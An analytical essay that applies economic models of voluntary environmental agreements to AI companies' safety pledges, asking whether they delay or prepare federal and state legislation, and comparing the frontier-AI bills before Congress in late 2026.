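Economists developed much of the theory of forestalling legislation by studying polluters. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator who offers a company a voluntary agreement while a law is possible. The company compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law, which is the law's cost multiplied by the chance that it passes.

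Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing. The company should accept any voluntary agreement that costs it less than $40 million. If the chance rises to 80%, it should accept any that costs less than $80 million. Therefore, a more credible threat of legislation generally produces a stronger agreement.

When several companies could avoid a law by making voluntary commitments, each would prefer the others to bear the cost. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign the White House Accord, but they would also benefit if it kept Congress from passing a strict law. Segerson and Miceli found that this incentive to free-ride can prevent an agreement.

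Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, added the public's side of the calculation. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, so people do it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. A company can prevent the campaign by volunteering enough. In an example with made-up numbers:

1. A law would give the public benefits worth 50, and campaigning for it would cost 20. The net gain is 30.
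2. A company adopts a voluntary measure worth 35. The law would now add only 15, which is less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns.
3. The public keeps the 35 and is better off than it would have been with the law.

Forestalling legislation does no harm here, because only a measure worth at least 30 would have stopped the campaign, and such a measure leaves the public at least as well off as the campaign would have.

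But the public has to know what the measure is worth. If people believe it is worth 35 and it delivers only 10, they don't campaign, and they end up 20 worse off than with the law. Whether forestalling legislation helps or harms the public therefore depends on verification, and METR's published findings are more useful for this than an audit a company can keep private.

The example also assumes that the campaign would certainly succeed. If its chance of success is *q*, a voluntary measure worth *V* stops the campaign when

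*q* × (50 − *V*) < 20

*V* has to exceed 30 if the campaign is certain to succeed, but only 10 if it has a 50% chance. Below 40%, the campaign isn't worth starting, so the company can prevent it by doing nothing. Companies facing a legislature that rarely passes laws can therefore offer very little, and a weak pledge may reflect a weak threat of legislation rather than bad faith.

Some evidence supports the theory that companies act voluntarily when they expect regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that companies reduced their toxic releases when membership grew. Growing membership could also mean that customers had become less tolerant of pollution, so the threat of regulation may not fully explain the reductions. In a later review, Segerson (2018) notes that several scholars consider voluntary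 approaches most effective when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them.

### Signing without intending to comply

The example treats a pledge as something a company either delivers or doesn't. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, asked when a company would keep a promise that nobody can enforce in court. If the company breaks it, the regulator can only ask the legislature for a law, which will arrive later. The company keeps its promise if

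*C(B)* ≤ *δ* × [*C(L)* + *x(L)*]

*C(B)* is the cost of keeping the promise, *C(L)* is the cost of complying with the law, and *x(L)* is what the company would spend lobbying to weaken that law. The discount factor *δ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the company cares about future costs.

Suppose keeping the promise costs 60, complying with the law would cost 80 and lobbying would cost 10. A patient company, with a discount factor *δ* of 0.9, treats the future cost of 90 as 81, which is more than 60, so it keeps its promise. An impatient company, with a *δ* of 0.5, treats the same cost as 45 and breaks its promise. It may sign anyway, because signing postpones the law.

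Frontier developers have reason to be impatient because falling a few months behind a competitor hurts them now, whereas a federal law might not bind them for years. A company may also sign a commitment sincerely and become less patient as competition increases, which would fit Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause.

Lobbying can weaken a law, so legislation isn't always better than a voluntary agreement, even when companies are impatient. In Glachant's model, a voluntary agreement never achieves the ideal result, but it does better than legislation in two situations. If the legislature resists lobbying and the company is patient, the threat of a strict law makes the company keep its promise. If the legislature gives in easily and the company is impatient, lobbying would weaken the law so much that even an unreliable promise does better. Legislation works better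 when companies are impatient and legislators can resist them. AI developers are probably impatient, so the choice depends largely on how well Congress and the states can resist their lobbying.

Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modeled companies, activists and regulators over time and found that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Regulating an ordinary pollutant a year late allows roughly a year of extra pollution. If Amodei's forecast about AI agents is right, regulating them a year late could do far more harm.

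### Do modest private rules reduce demand for law?

The theory assumes that people want less regulation once companies have acted. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this with experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that can demand environmental rules. They presented voluntary environmental programs to each group and measured how support for government regulation changed. The conservation organization Audubon helped them reach the activists.

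Relatively modest programs were enough to dissuade voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter regulation. The results for activists and officials are more worrying because these groups usually know more about regulation than the average voter and might have been harder to satisfy.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. If the same is true of AI, the broad membership that makes the Accord more useful as a safety measure also makes it more likely to reduce demand for a law.

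These were survey experiments about pollution, and in a real debate people also hear critics call a program inadequate. Two other studies, on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, found that voluntary action can also have the opposite effect. Company announcements could increase public support for laws requiring the same practices, though the effect varied with people's politics. Seeing companies change may convince some people that there is a problem worth legislating about.

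### How safety frameworks became legal duties

The history of safety frameworks is the best evidence that voluntary commitments can prepare the way for law. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and the Seoul signatories promised in May 2024 to publish their own. California's legislature was then considering SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for some of the harm they caused. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

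The state bills that followed relied more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). As they stood in July 2025, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill would all have required major developers to publish safety and security protocols explaining how they assessed risks, reduced them and protected their models. These protocols closely resembled documents that companies were already writing voluntarily.

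In June 2026, after SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, brought the idea to Congress in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks, ArcaMax reported. Some of its definitions were broader than those in the state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, under the draft, a catastrophic risk did not have to involve a single incident, and an event that harmed nobody could count as a critical safety incident.

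CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks. It also notes that OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. Licensing is much stricter, because a developer without a license cannot release its model. The states instead required developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies had already agreed to do.

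Voluntary practice may have forestalled stricter legislation by leading legislators to settle for less. The veto of SB 1047 suggests another explanation, that legislators turned to frameworks because a stricter law could not get past the governor. Both may be true. Companies had shown that frameworks were workable, which would have made them an obvious choice for legislators who needed a bill that could pass.

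In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act was already law when companies signed the code of practice in 2025, and a company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties. The code therefore cannot prevent legislation, but it can influence how much regulators demand in practice, because they will tend to treat compliance with the code as sufficient.

The proposal for embedded evaluators moved toward legislation much faster than safety frameworks did. Amodei proposed them in September 2026. The next day, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. By early December, three House members had drafted a bill to put government evaluators inside the companies.

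### Signs of delay

Some officials openly prefer voluntary pledges to legislation, which is the clearest sign that pledges can displace law. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation in favor of voluntary commitments by the industry. Opponents of legislation can now offer the Accord as an alternative.

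Congress has moved slowly. Obernolte and Trahan's draft was 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into separate bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules for frontier models were in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a December floor vote on a combined bill.

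However, the Accord cannot explain a delay that began before anyone signed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on September 13 that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump dismissed the AI executives' warnings the next day (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The Accord came two weeks later. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), until the spring the White House had dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to override state laws on it. Earlier pledges may have contributed to this attitude, but the administration opposed regulation in general and did not need them as a reason.

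Congress had ordinary reasons for delay as well. Members disagreed about overriding state laws, and the House left in September to campaign for the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Democrats considered a special House panel on AI after the election, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

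Demand for legislation also continued after the Accord. Nine days after the signing, Senator Adam Schiff said that the argument for self-policing was not "sufficient", because companies that put safety first risk falling behind their competitors. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Stronger bills appeared within weeks of the election.

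### The proposals before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress as of December 4, 2026, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status on December 4, 2026 | Who would evaluate models | Main features |
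|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Revised version of a July bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Introduced in the Senate | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, limits on the growth of capabilities, and liability for what models do to third parties without their developers intending it |

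The FRONTIER Act changed considerably in a few months. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three sponsors from each party for the July version. According to Policy Gradients, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It no longer has Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan says they are still talking.

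The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Celeste Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline on November 19. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the center to ban fully automated AI research. A public agency could then impose pacing instead of leaving it to agreement among companies.

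The bill's main weakness is how long it would take to apply. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment. If the sponsors introduced the bill in the new Congress in January 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53 did in California, it would become law around the end of September 2027, and most duties would begin in the spring of 2029. Even if the bill passed that quickly, voluntary measures would have to cover the period until then.

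None of these proposals is close to passing. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill will also need either the signature of a president who prefers voluntary commitments or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster.

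### Anthropic's leaked bill

Companies also draft legislation. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

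The leak supports the suspicion that a company can ask for regulation in public and for a milder version in private. But six weeks later, Amodei publicly proposed a law stricter on all three points. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, or the draft may have been an opening offer that the company thought could pass. The text its lobbyists support in the new Congress will be better evidence of its position than either document.

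### Are the largest companies writing rules only they can meet?

Companies can avoid strict regulation by forestalling legislation, but some critics accuse AI companies of wanting regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Trump raised a similar suspicion in September when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

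The economic argument behind the charge is sound. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while one with $25 billion would spend 0.02%. Waiting for approval also hurts a company with a single model more than one with many other products to sell.

Legislators have tried to limit this effect. New York reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and the June draft in Congress exempted companies with revenue of $50 million or less from its rules for frontier developers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act scaled its audits to a company's revenue and resources, WLRN reported. These thresholds protect start-ups but do less for a mid-sized company that is just large enough to be covered and is trying to catch up with the leaders.

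Defenders of the companies reply that the leaders asked for stricter duties than the Accord imposes. Amodei's November plan would impose a waiting period on Anthropic and let regulators stop its training, and the Accord does neither. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have signed the Accord and said nothing more.

The reply is partly convincing, but a company risks little by asking for a strict law that is unlikely to pass. By Segerson and Miceli's reasoning, a law that would cost a company $1 billion and has a 5% chance of passing has an expected cost of $50 million. The good publicity from supporting it might be worth that much. A request for regulation is more convincing when the company keeps supporting the bill after passage becomes likely.

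A company can also engage in both forestalling and capture. It might support a moderate federal law because it prefers that law to stricter state laws and because smaller competitors would struggle to comply. The leaked bill would fit this pattern if its final version still overrode stronger state laws. The three proposals now before Congress fit it less well because none would override those laws.

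The risk of regulatory capture is also not a good reason to prefer voluntary rules to legislation. The six companies in the Accord will write their own minimum standards, and no procedure gives smaller competitors a say. In a legislature, competitors can testify and propose amendments, and journalists can read the text before it takes effect.

### What would have happened without the pledges?

The record since 2023 fits both views. Companies made pledges, and three states later wrote a central part of them into law, which supports the view that pledges prepare legislation. Congress's not having passed a general law on frontier AI in more than three years is evidence for delay, though nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the pledges.

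Comparing places with more and fewer pledges would not show whether pledges delay or prepare legislation, because companies volunteer most when they expect a law. Pledges and laws could therefore appear together even if the pledges slowed the laws down. It is also hard to tell which events of 2026, if any, changed legislators' minds, because the attack on Hugging Face, the Accord and a midterm election in which AI was a major issue all took place within about four months.

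Congress may have failed to regulate AI simply because it is slow, in which case the pledges may have made little difference to federal legislation. Schiff writes that Congress also failed to regulate social media and foreign interference online over the past decade. The pledges probably mattered more in the states, which were ready to legislate and could copy an existing document.

Researchers could at least measure part of the effect by repeating Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiment. They could describe the Accord to a randomly chosen half of a group of voters or legislative staff, then ask the whole group whether they support the SAFE AI Act. The results would show whether the Accord reduces support for a law, but not whether the lost support would have been enough to pass one.
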